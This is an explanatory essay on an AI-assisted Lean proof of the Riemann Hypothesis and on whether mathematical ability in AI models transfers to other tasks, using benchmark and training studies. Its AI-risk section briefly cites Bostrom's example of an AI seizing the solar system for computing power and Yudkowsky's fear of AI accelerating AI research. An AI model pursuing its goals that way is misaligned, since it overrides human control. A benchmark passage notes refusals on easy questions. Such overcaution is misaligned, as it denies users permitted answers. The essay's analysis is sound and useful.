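Volunteers checked the code within about a day. They first had to make sure that it proved the right statement, which was relatively easy because Mathlib, Lean's community library of mathematics, already contained the hypothesis in wording that experts had vetted. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's statement exactly. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof.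 Using several checkers guards against the kind of bug that had let through the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. Two of the checkers have also been formally proved to be incapable of accepting a false proof.

Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks, which finished on 21 November without errors. He documents them in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

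A rival proof fared worse. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil publicised a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked without AI. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, reports that about ninety people and their coding agents translated the draft into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also showed that the argument depended on a step equivalent to the hypothesis.

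We don't have to trust Anthropic to know whether Alpöge's proof is correct, but we do have to rely on Alpöge's account of who contributed what. He works for Anthropic, which went public the day before the announcement. Neuroskeptic (2026) notes in *What The AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Means for Science* that the company hasn't released the full logs.

### How unexpected was it?

Mathematicians had long assumed that the hypothesis was true, so the surprise was who proved it and when. The forecasts below come from *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Metaculus, Mowshowitz, and Williams, 2026).

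| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users, on a related question | By November 2025 | Proof in December 2059 |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | Proof in the 2040s |
| Terence Tao | About October 2026 | AI-assisted proof perhaps in 2050 |
| Superforecasters | 2026 | 10% chance that any further Millennium problem falls by the end of the year |
| Metaculus users | Just before the announcement | Proof in about 2035 |

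Mowshowitz warns that many Metaculus users don't keep their forecasts up to date, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though nowhere near 2026.

A date also doesn't tell us how surprised a forecaster should be. Suppose someone gave even odds of a proof by the end of 2035, and thought that for as long as the problem stayed open, a proof was equally likely in any week. In mid-November 2026 there were about 475 weeks left, so this person's chance of a proof in the last six weeks of 2026 was

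$$1 - 2^{-6/475} \approx 0.9\%$$

The superforecasters' 10% sounds much less sceptical, but it covered several problems, and many people thought Riemann was the hardest. Claude did worse than either. When asked for the chance of a proof within 40 days, it answered 0.05% and said that anything above 0.5% would be badly miscalibrated. The question seems to have come after the announcement, and Claude later recognised that the question itself should have made it suspicious.

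The night before the announcement, a dinner guest asked the computer scientist Scott Aaronson whether an AI proof was still several years away. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls mentioning October's weaker result and replying that one shouldn't be sure of such things any more, but the news amazed him the next morning anyway.

These forecasters may have underestimated the AI or overestimated the difficulty of the problem. They also presumably didn't know that a specialist with access to an unreleased model was close to a proof. We can't tell from the size of their error which of these mattered most.

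### A warning named in advance

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the result is alarming. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he says that over three decades, people had named a proof of the hypothesis more often than any other mathematical result as an early warning of dangerously advanced AI. He expects the methods behind the proof to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including research on how to build better AI. He compares the announcement to a private company producing a million tons of partly enriched uranium, which isn't yet fit for a bomb but shows that the process works.

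He also has an answer to his own earlier argument about selection, that the first famous tasks to fall will tend to be the ones whose difficulty we overestimated. With earlier results, he says, we could reasonably wonder whether AI was picking off the famous problems that happened to suit it. Here people had chosen the problem beforehand. Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, reproduces an earlier post in which Yudkowsky himself treated it as a dangerous threshold. Andrew Sutherland, a number theorist at MIT, had made a similar remark. In Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve*, he said he wouldn't want to meet an AI that could prove the hypothesis. (In November he helped to check the proof.)

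Naming a problem in advance prevents people from choosing their evidence afterwards, but it doesn't show that the problem requires broad ability. People had also named chess in advance. In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. Deep Blue was a successful chess machine, but it had not reached that core.

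Another common example comes from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which an AI asked to prove the hypothesis turns the solar system into computing hardware. Bostrom was illustrating how a harmless goal could be dangerous in a superintelligent system. His example doesn't show that only a superintelligent system could find a proof.

Perhaps the problem was simply easier than anyone thought. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, regards such suggestions as mostly wishful thinking. He quotes a reply by Nate Soares, who accepts the suggestion but worries that much more efficient AI algorithms may also be easier to find than expected. The worry is reasonable, since we were badly wrong about one very hard problem and may be wrong about another. It should make us less certain about AI research, but we would still need evidence that the two kinds of problem are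 easy for the same reasons.

### Deep Blue again?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about AI, is also amazed by the result but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) stresses that a brilliant mathematician steered the work for months, and he doubts that current AI could have managed alone. He argues that if AGI had arrived, Alpöge wouldn't have been needed. He also points out that Lean works because mathematics has exact rules, and that Mathlib contains over two million lines of mathematics that people wrote over many years. Neither tool is much use in medicine or business. He compares the result to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, an astonishing use of brute force that didn't generalise to much else.

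It is hard to assess how much Alpöge's guidance mattered. The mathematician who blogs as Persiflage finds him unusually good at getting new theorems out of AI, but in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026) can't tell how much of this is skill and how much is access to better models and more computing. The failed attempt in August doesn't help much, because by November Alpöge had October's results to build on and may have had a better model. A better test would be to run the same model on the same starting material without him, or with another number theorist guiding it.

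AI can do serious mathematics with much less guidance. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports, citing Quanta Magazine, that Alpöge provided months of expert steering, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. So Marcus may be right that this proof needed Alpöge, but that wouldn't show that AI needs a mathematician in general.

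The comparison with IBM's Deep Blue is weaker because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude is a general-purpose model that people also use to write software and draft letters. Yates instead compares the proof to AlphaGo's move 37, which changed how experts saw their own game. That comparison seems closer, although Go players could study the move the same evening and nobody can yet explain the whole proof.

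Still, a general-purpose model can have a narrow skill. Claude had plenty of practice at mathematics, and Lean could reject its mistakes while it searched for this proof. Neuroskeptic, a neuroscientist, thinks Claude must have tried a vast number of approaches that failed. Biologists can't work this way, because experiments are slow and the data may mislead them. Only one doubt remains from the Deep Blue comparison, which is whether a method that depends on exact checking will work without it.

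### A proof that nobody can explain

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object to the way people talk about the result. For most of history, they argue, mathematicians who proved a theorem had to grasp the ideas that made it true. They could share those ideas, and others could check the argument without trusting anyone. Many people regard a formal proof as the ideal because it leaves nothing out. But if it is too long to follow, readers have to trust the software, and they learn that the theorem is true without learning why.

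Kevin Buzzard, a leading figure in the formalisation of mathematics, made much the same complaint. McBurnett quotes him as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

This is a good account of what mathematicians want, and a formal proof can fail to provide it. But it is a more limited objection to judging AI by formal proofs, because finding a correct proof and explaining it are different abilities. The Lean check is evidence only of the ability to find one. The unpublished 250,000 pages suggest that Claude was much worse at explaining the proof, at least on its first attempt.

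The gap has already narrowed. McBurnett reports that by the end of November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic had used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 300,000 lines, roughly 58 times fewer than the original, with a reading guide. Rubinstein produced a 265-page exposition with the help of three AI systems, but it still assumes thirteen important steps without proving them, so a reader who finishes it will understand the plan of the proof better than why it works.

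Two days after the announcement, Marcus complained that no new techniques or general lessons had emerged. Within ten days the company Axiom had extended the method to families of number fields, although its result depends on three published theorems that nobody has yet checked in Lean as part of the proof. This extension is an early sign that the method has uses beyond the original problem. It is still unclear whether the method contains a new concept in Benson-Tilsen's sense.

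### What the proof can decide

The case is strong evidence that formal benchmarks are related to research mathematics. Scores rose on contest problems, then on FrontierMath, before models succeeded on open problems. But the benchmarks were a poor guide to timing. Someone who saw the best model score 3% on Bloom's Erdős problems in early September could easily have concluded that the Riemann hypothesis would not be proved for years. That test had a small budget and included neither an expert to guide the model nor a company's unreleased systems.

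It is much harder to judge general ability from the proof. Few people expected it, but developers had prepared their models for mathematics more thoroughly than for almost anything else, so the models succeeded in an area they had been trained for. A system with broad ability might have helped to find this proof, but so might one with extraordinary skill at mathematics and little skill elsewhere. The 17 million lines of Lean don't rule out the kind of model Williams imagines, which solves the hardest problems in mathematics but struggles to plan a wedding.

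More proofs won't settle the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Marcus either, because both would expect them. Mowshowitz reports that a prediction market's odds that someone would resolve P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50% within about a week. He thinks that was an overreaction. Even if someone does resolve it by then, Marcus could call the result another success for exact checking.

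AI research is a better place to look for a difference. Researchers can test an idea by training a model in a new way and measuring whether it improves, but each test takes time and money, and a higher score may not mean a better model. If Yudkowsky is right, AI should soon start finding much better ways to build AI, with less and less help from people. He expects the danger in the "unpredictably immediate future" but gives no deadline, so a year without it wouldn't refute him. If Marcus is right, the largest gains should stay in fields where answers can be checked exactly, and experts should still have to steer the hardest work there.

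Snider also expects AI to speed up AI research, but he is reassured that superhuman research has arrived before broad autonomy in the world. He takes the proof as evidence that an AI can be clever enough to help with AI safety research without being too dangerous to trust with it. De Toffoli and Duede make no forecast about ability, but their argument suggests that mathematicians will keep looking for a proof they can follow, no matter how many programs accept the existing one.

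## Does success at mathematics carry over to other tasks?

If a model helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, someone might expect it to be good at planning a wedding too. They may assume that models that do well at mathematics also tend to do well at everything else. They may think that training on mathematics makes a model better at other work, an effect researchers call *transfer*. Or they may think that a model that can do something so hard must be able to do easy things reliably.

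People often confuse these assumptions, but each can be true without the others. If companies train every new model separately to prove theorems and to plan weddings, the two abilities will improve together without any transfer between them. And mathematics training could make a model much better at planning weddings, yet the model could still leave a guest off the seating plan one time in twenty.

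### Why abilities go together in people

The psychologist Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that people's scores on almost any two tests of mental ability correlate positively. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that a single general factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores on a set of such tests. So it's reasonable to expect someone who is very good at mathematics to have an above-average vocabulary.

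Psychologists still disagree about why scores on different tests correlate. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* compares three explanations. One general ability may affect every score, each test may draw on many small abilities, some of which other tests also use, or abilities may help each other to grow. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* supports the third explanation with a study of 785 people aged 14 to 25, most of whom took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those with larger vocabularies improved more in reasoning, and better reasoners improved more in vocabulary.

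None of these explanations has to apply to machines. A child's reasoning and vocabulary develop together over years of school and conversation, but a developer can give a model a million mathematics problems and nothing else. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) argues that training on material similar to the tests removes the correlations that make human scores predictive.

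The same test may also measure different things in people and machines. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) explains that we can compare two groups' scores only if the test has *measurement invariance*, meaning that its questions measure the same thing in both groups. For example, a mental arithmetic test partly measures memory in a person, but not in a pocket calculator.

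### Do models that are good at mathematics do well elsewhere?

Models' scores on different benchmarks correlate strongly. Epoch AI measured this with rank correlations, which are 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order and around 0 if the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. So a model that ranks high in mathematics usually ranks high in coding too.

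Epoch AI warns that comparing models from different years inflates these figures. Shoe size and vocabulary correlate among schoolchildren for a similar reason, because both increase with age. Suppose we rank three models from 2020 and three from 2025. Within each year, the best mathematician is the worst wedding planner and the worst mathematician is the best planner, but every 2025 model beats every 2020 model at both. The rank correlation within each year is −1. Across all six models it is

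$$1-\frac{6\,(4+0+4+4+0+4)}{6\,(6^2-1)}\approx 0.54$$

where the numbers in the upper bracket are the squared differences between each model's two ranks. Real comparisons can cover an even longer period. The results for METR Time Horizons, which measures how long a task AI can complete, run from a 2019 version of GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* adds that FrontierMath's correlations may be high for the same reason, although current models do differ on it.

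Across 19 models with scores on five benchmarks, Krakauer found that a single general factor accounted for 90% of the variation. That is far more than among people, but it doesn't show that models have more general intelligence than we do, because a psychologist who tested toddlers and professors together would also find a very large general factor. Krakauer tried to remove the effect of time by subtracting the average improvement over time from each benchmark, and the factor's share fell to 77%. So time explains some of the correlation but not most of it.

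Models may also be becoming more specialised. On four of the benchmarks, the general factor accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards. Four models are too few to establish a trend, as Krakauer acknowledges.

### One large factor and a weaker second one

*Principal component analysis* summarises many scores with a few numbers. Given a dozen benchmark scores for each model, it finds the weighted sum, called the first component, that preserves as much as possible of the differences between models. The method then finds a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much as possible of the remaining differences.

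If $k$ benchmarks all correlate with each other at $r$, and we put their scores on a common scale, the first component captures this share of the variation:

$$\frac{1+(k-1)\,r}{k}$$

If ten benchmarks all correlate with each other at 0.7, the first component explains 73% of the variance. We should therefore expect a large first component given the correlations above, and finding one isn't separate evidence that a single ability causes them.

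Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied the method to benchmarks created since 2023. The first component captured about half the variation, with positive weights of similar size on tests as different as science questions and coding. The second component was much weaker and only borderline significant. It had positive weights on tests of agentic skill, in which a model has to operate a computer or do office work over many steps, and negative weights on two visual tests and FrontierMath's top tier. A model that scores high on this component is better at agentic tasks, and worse at vision and mathematics, than its general level suggests.

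The five models that scored highest on the component were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. This fits Anthropic's focus on coding agents.

Epoch AI describes two worlds that could produce such scores. In a "deep" world, a single ability underlies apparently unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on each. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. Epoch AI takes Claude's results as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on agents hadn't made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

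The pattern may not last. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reported in May that the gap in mathematics seemed to be narrowing, and by November Claude had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. We can't tell from this whether Claude's general ability grew enough to cover mathematics or Anthropic put more work into mathematics.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

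Encouraged by the correlations, Epoch AI combined many benchmarks into one number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses the approach of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index draws on 41 benchmarks. Most models have been tested on only some of them, so the method compares benchmarks through the models tested on several. A school could similarly compare two exams that different pupils sat, as long as some sat both.

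Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula, which applies the item response theory of educational testing to whole benchmarks. A model with capability $C$ should get this score on a benchmark with difficulty $D$ and slope $\alpha$:

$$\text{expected score}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50%. Near that point, a steeper slope means that the same difference in capability produces a larger difference in score. For example, ARC-AGI and WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML has a slope of 0.08. A model with a capability of 150 should therefore score 72% on ARC-AGI and 59% on WeirdML.

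Epoch AI estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding values that fit the observed scores, and reports a range of plausible values for each model. The units are arbitrary, so it fixes the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The index is useful for comparing models that never took the same tests, especially after older tests saturate. But it can't show that a single general ability exists, because the formula assumes one by giving each model a single $C$. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that a highly specialised model may get a low index despite being very capable in its own field.

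### When two tests of a single ability disagree

In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) tested whether a single number is enough to summarise a model's ability, using public leaderboard scores on twelve benchmarks from July 2026. Four were "economic" benchmarks, meant to represent paid professional work or multi-step tasks with software tools. A buyer would want to know whether these measure anything that a general score misses. Zhu set the hypotheses and thresholds in advance. The main analysis covered 96 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting.

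Zhu used a structural test to check whether the economic benchmarks vary together in a way that the general factor doesn't explain, and found that they don't. By Zhu's chosen rule, the data supported only one factor, even after adjusting for release date.

A predictive test gave a different result. Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. The average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation in the economic benchmarks, and a summary with three factors explained 81%. The improvement was small but larger than chance would easily produce. It also appeared for the other eight benchmarks, so it wasn't limited to economic work.

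Zhu suggests that the tests give different results partly because they require different amounts of evidence. The structural test counts a second factor only if it explains more variation than random data would produce, a condition that is hard to meet with 96 configurations. In the predictive test, the extra factors only have to reduce the error a little. The result also depends on the prediction method. Linear methods, which fit best, predicted better with several factors, while methods based on decision trees predicted better with the single average.

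So a single number accounts for most of the differences between these models' benchmark scores, but probably not all of them. Someone choosing between two models released in the same month should still look at their scores on the benchmarks most similar to the job they have in mind.

### Does training on mathematics improve other things?

To find out whether training a model on mathematics improves its performance on other tasks, researchers have to train it on mathematics alone. The leading companies train their models on many subjects at once, so the best evidence comes from smaller models.

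In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) first compared more than 20 published models trained to reason. Most that succeeded at mathematics failed to carry their gains over to other subjects. Models trained by reinforcement learning did better than those trained by *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate worked examples. But the published models also differed in size, data and design, so the researchers ran a controlled experiment.

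They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with 14 billion parameters, on the same mathematics problems. They fine-tuned some copies on solutions written by a larger model, keeping only the solutions that reached the right answer. They trained another copy by reinforcement learning, with no worked solutions, only a reward for correct answers. The table shows some of the scores, in per cent. The fine-tuned copy in the table learned from solutions with long reasoning.

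| What the benchmark tests | Before training | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Hard science questions (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Common sense (MC-TACO) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
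| Questions in a conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

Both methods greatly improved mathematics, science and planning. But fine-tuning made the model much worse at following instructions and at common sense, whereas reinforcement learning preserved these abilities or improved them slightly. Huan and colleagues also found that fine-tuning changed the model's internal workings and word choice much more than reinforcement learning did, even on questions unrelated to mathematics.

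To summarise such results, they defined a transferability index:

$$\text{index}=100\times\frac{\text{average relative gain on other tasks}}{\text{average relative gain on mathematics}}$$

A relative gain is the change in a score divided by the original score, so a rise from 10% to 15% is a relative gain of 50%. On four tasks that need little reasoning, the copy trained with reinforcement learning had an index of +29.3. The fine-tuned copy in the table scored −41.2, and another copy, fine-tuned on solutions without long reasoning, scored −250.2.

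The index can mislead because it divides the change on other tasks by the gain in mathematics, so a small gain exaggerates the loss. The copy with an index of −250.2 looks six times worse than the one with −41.2, but its scores on the other tasks fell less, by 45% on average compared with 65%. Its index is lower because its mathematics scores rose by only 18%.

The +29.3 also depends heavily on one benchmark, CoQA, whose score nearly tripled from a very low start. Without it, the index would be about +5. Some of CoQA's rise may come from learning to give answers in the expected form. The raw scores support the more modest conclusion that reinforcement learning on mathematics did little harm elsewhere and helped a good deal with some other kinds of reasoning.

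Training on worked examples can sometimes improve performance on other tasks. In *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that short worked solutions to mathematics problems helped little with other reasoning and often hurt it. But a model fine-tuned on only 817 long solutions, which included checks and corrections, improved by about 10% on GPQA and 12% on a logic test, relative to its earlier scores. It also began to write longer answers in other subjects. It may have learned to think for longer, which would help with many tasks without adding knowledge of them.

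### Why the results conflict

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeated the reinforcement learning experiment on two models, using Huan and colleagues' problems. Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. So even with identical training data, improvement at mathematics didn't reliably predict how performance on other tasks would change.

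Their explanation is that this training mostly changes which strategies a model chooses. They had Qwen answer 240 questions 16 times each, both before and after training. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one coding question, the original model used three strategies, while the trained model used binary search (which keeps halving the range of possible answers) all 16 times. The trained model also used some strategies that hadn't appeared in the original model's answers, but the original model may use them too rarely for them to show up in 16 attempts.

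In a simplified version of their theory, training removes the strategies that mathematics rewards less and keeps the model's old preferences among the rest. Suppose a model uses algebra half the time, systematic search 30% of the time and comparison with a similar case 20% of the time. If mathematics training rewards algebra and search equally and never rewards comparison, the new chance of search is

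$$\frac{0.30}{0.50+0.30}=37.5\%$$

and the chance of comparison is zero. The model will improve at a new task that requires search. It will get worse at one that requires comparison with a similar case, as working out how to seat two feuding uncles might.

The theory can also explain another conflict, the finding that trained models often solve more problems than the original model on the first try but fewer when both get many tries. In the example, the original model would almost certainly try comparison at least once in 1,024 attempts, but the trained one never would. Training can also make a rare, useful strategy more common. On a puzzle called BoxNet, Qwen's success rate on a single try rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share of problems it solved within 1,024 tries rose from 34% to 51%.

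This is a plausible way to reconcile the results, but it is easier to apply after an experiment than before one. To predict whether mathematics would help with weddings, we would need to know which strategies weddings require, which of those mathematics rewards, and which the model already preferred. The experiments also trained fairly small models on mathematics problems with known answers. Training a leading model to prove new theorems might have different effects.

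### Does a high ceiling imply a high floor?

Even if mathematics training makes a model much better at other tasks, the model may still be unreliable at them. Its *ceiling* is the hardest work it can do at least some of the time. Its *reliability floor* is the share of easy tasks it gets right every time, even when they are repeated or slightly varied.

Kelly and colleagues built *Humanity's First Exam* to measure the floor of models' abilities. It has 544 easy questions in 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants. In one question, models see a picture of coffee mugs and must count the ones in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, they must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The researchers gave each question six times to each of 18 models, without tools such as web search or code execution.

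The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average was only 86% when the researchers required consistency, which they scored by family. For each question, they calculated the probability that four answers drawn at random from the model's six would all be correct. If $c$ of the six were correct, that probability is

$$\binom{c}{4}\bigg/\binom{6}{4}$$

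or 1 for six correct answers, 1/3 for five and 1/15 for four. With three or fewer, it is zero. The score for a family is the product of the probabilities for its four questions.

| Correct answers out of six, for each question | Accuracy on a single try | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 6, 6, 6 | 100% | 100% |
| 6, 6, 6, 5 | 96% | 33% |
| 6, 6, 5, 5 | 92% | 11% |
| 6, 6, 6, 3 | 88% | 0% |

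This standard is severe, since a model loses two thirds of the marks for a family if it gets one answer in 24 wrong. A model with an independent 97.8% chance of success on each try would get 16 in a row right only about 70% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, had 97.8% accuracy on a single try, but its consistency score was 92.4%. It scored well above 70% because it failed a few questions nearly every time and got almost all the others right every time.

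Across the 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong and half from questions that it got wrong only sometimes. Failing one question was only weak evidence that a model would fail variants of that question. In one set of four variants about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant and mostly answered the other three correctly, whereas a person who can solve three versions of a simple problem can nearly always solve the fourth.

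### What the models get wrong

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Models most often misjudged a position, direction or path in a picture, or miscounted objects. The 73% covers all 18 models, including small and cheap ones, and more than half of the questions include a picture. A language model sorted the wrong answers by cause, although a second one produced nearly the same share.

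Letting a model reason for longer helped much more with mathematical and rule-following questions than with visual ones. When the researchers lowered the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, its consistency fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual questions. A model that reasons for longer can catch a slip in a calculation, but the extra reasoning doesn't help much if it has misread the picture.

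Models with higher peak performance often have better worst-case performance too, but not always. Gemini 4 Neon, a mid-range model, was more consistent than Carbon, Google's flagship. Anthropic's flagship, Claude Fable 5.2, had a consistency score of 73.7%, and about three points of the shortfall came from refusals and answers that ran too long.

People also made mistakes, but different ones from the models. They were right 91% of the time on the original questions in the final exam, which is lower than the best models' accuracy on a single try. Among all the candidate questions, people did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, while counting objects and reading text in pictures were among their easiest tasks. Human and model accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.64 across 19 kinds of question, so no single scale of difficulty can fit both groups, as Moravec's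 paradox suggests.

### Questions chosen because models failed them

The researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five existing models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and they chose the variants in a similar way. The questions are therefore not a random sample of easy ones. The researchers also looked for failures that would seem absurd, and removed questions that fewer than three out of four people could answer.

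The results therefore don't measure how often models fail at everyday tasks. Suppose a model always fails the same 10,000 out of a million easy questions. It would score zero on an exam made only from those questions, despite getting 99% of easy questions right. A new model that failed 10,000 other questions instead would score 100%. Most of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, so their scores depend partly on how many weaknesses they share with the older models.

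The selection also affects the comparison with people. Someone could collect questions that people often get wrong and models get right, such as long multiplications without paper, and conclude that people have a low floor. *Humanity's First Exam* is good evidence that very capable models still have weaknesses that most people lack, but poor evidence about how common those weaknesses are or whether models are less reliable than people overall.

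Other visual tests have found much larger gaps. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) asked models, for example, to count tangled loops or separate regions in a picture. Three people averaged 96.1%, while the best of six models, GPT-5.5, got 10.6%. Claude Fable 5, which scored 90.2% on FrontierMath's top tier, got 3.5%. These results are from July, and newer models may do much better.

One experiment suggests how good average performance can hide such failures. In a large model, researchers rarely know which intermediate steps a task requires or whether the model performs them. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) avoided this problem with a two-layer artificial task, in which the upper layer depends on sums that the lower one computes. Networks trained on the upper layer learned an uneven version of the lower one. On ordinary cases, their average error was less than a thirtieth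 of the study's limit. But on specially constructed cases, the probabilities they gave could be wrong by 25 percentage points, and many of their misreadings occurred close to a cutoff between categories. The uneven lower layer explained some, but not all, of these failures.
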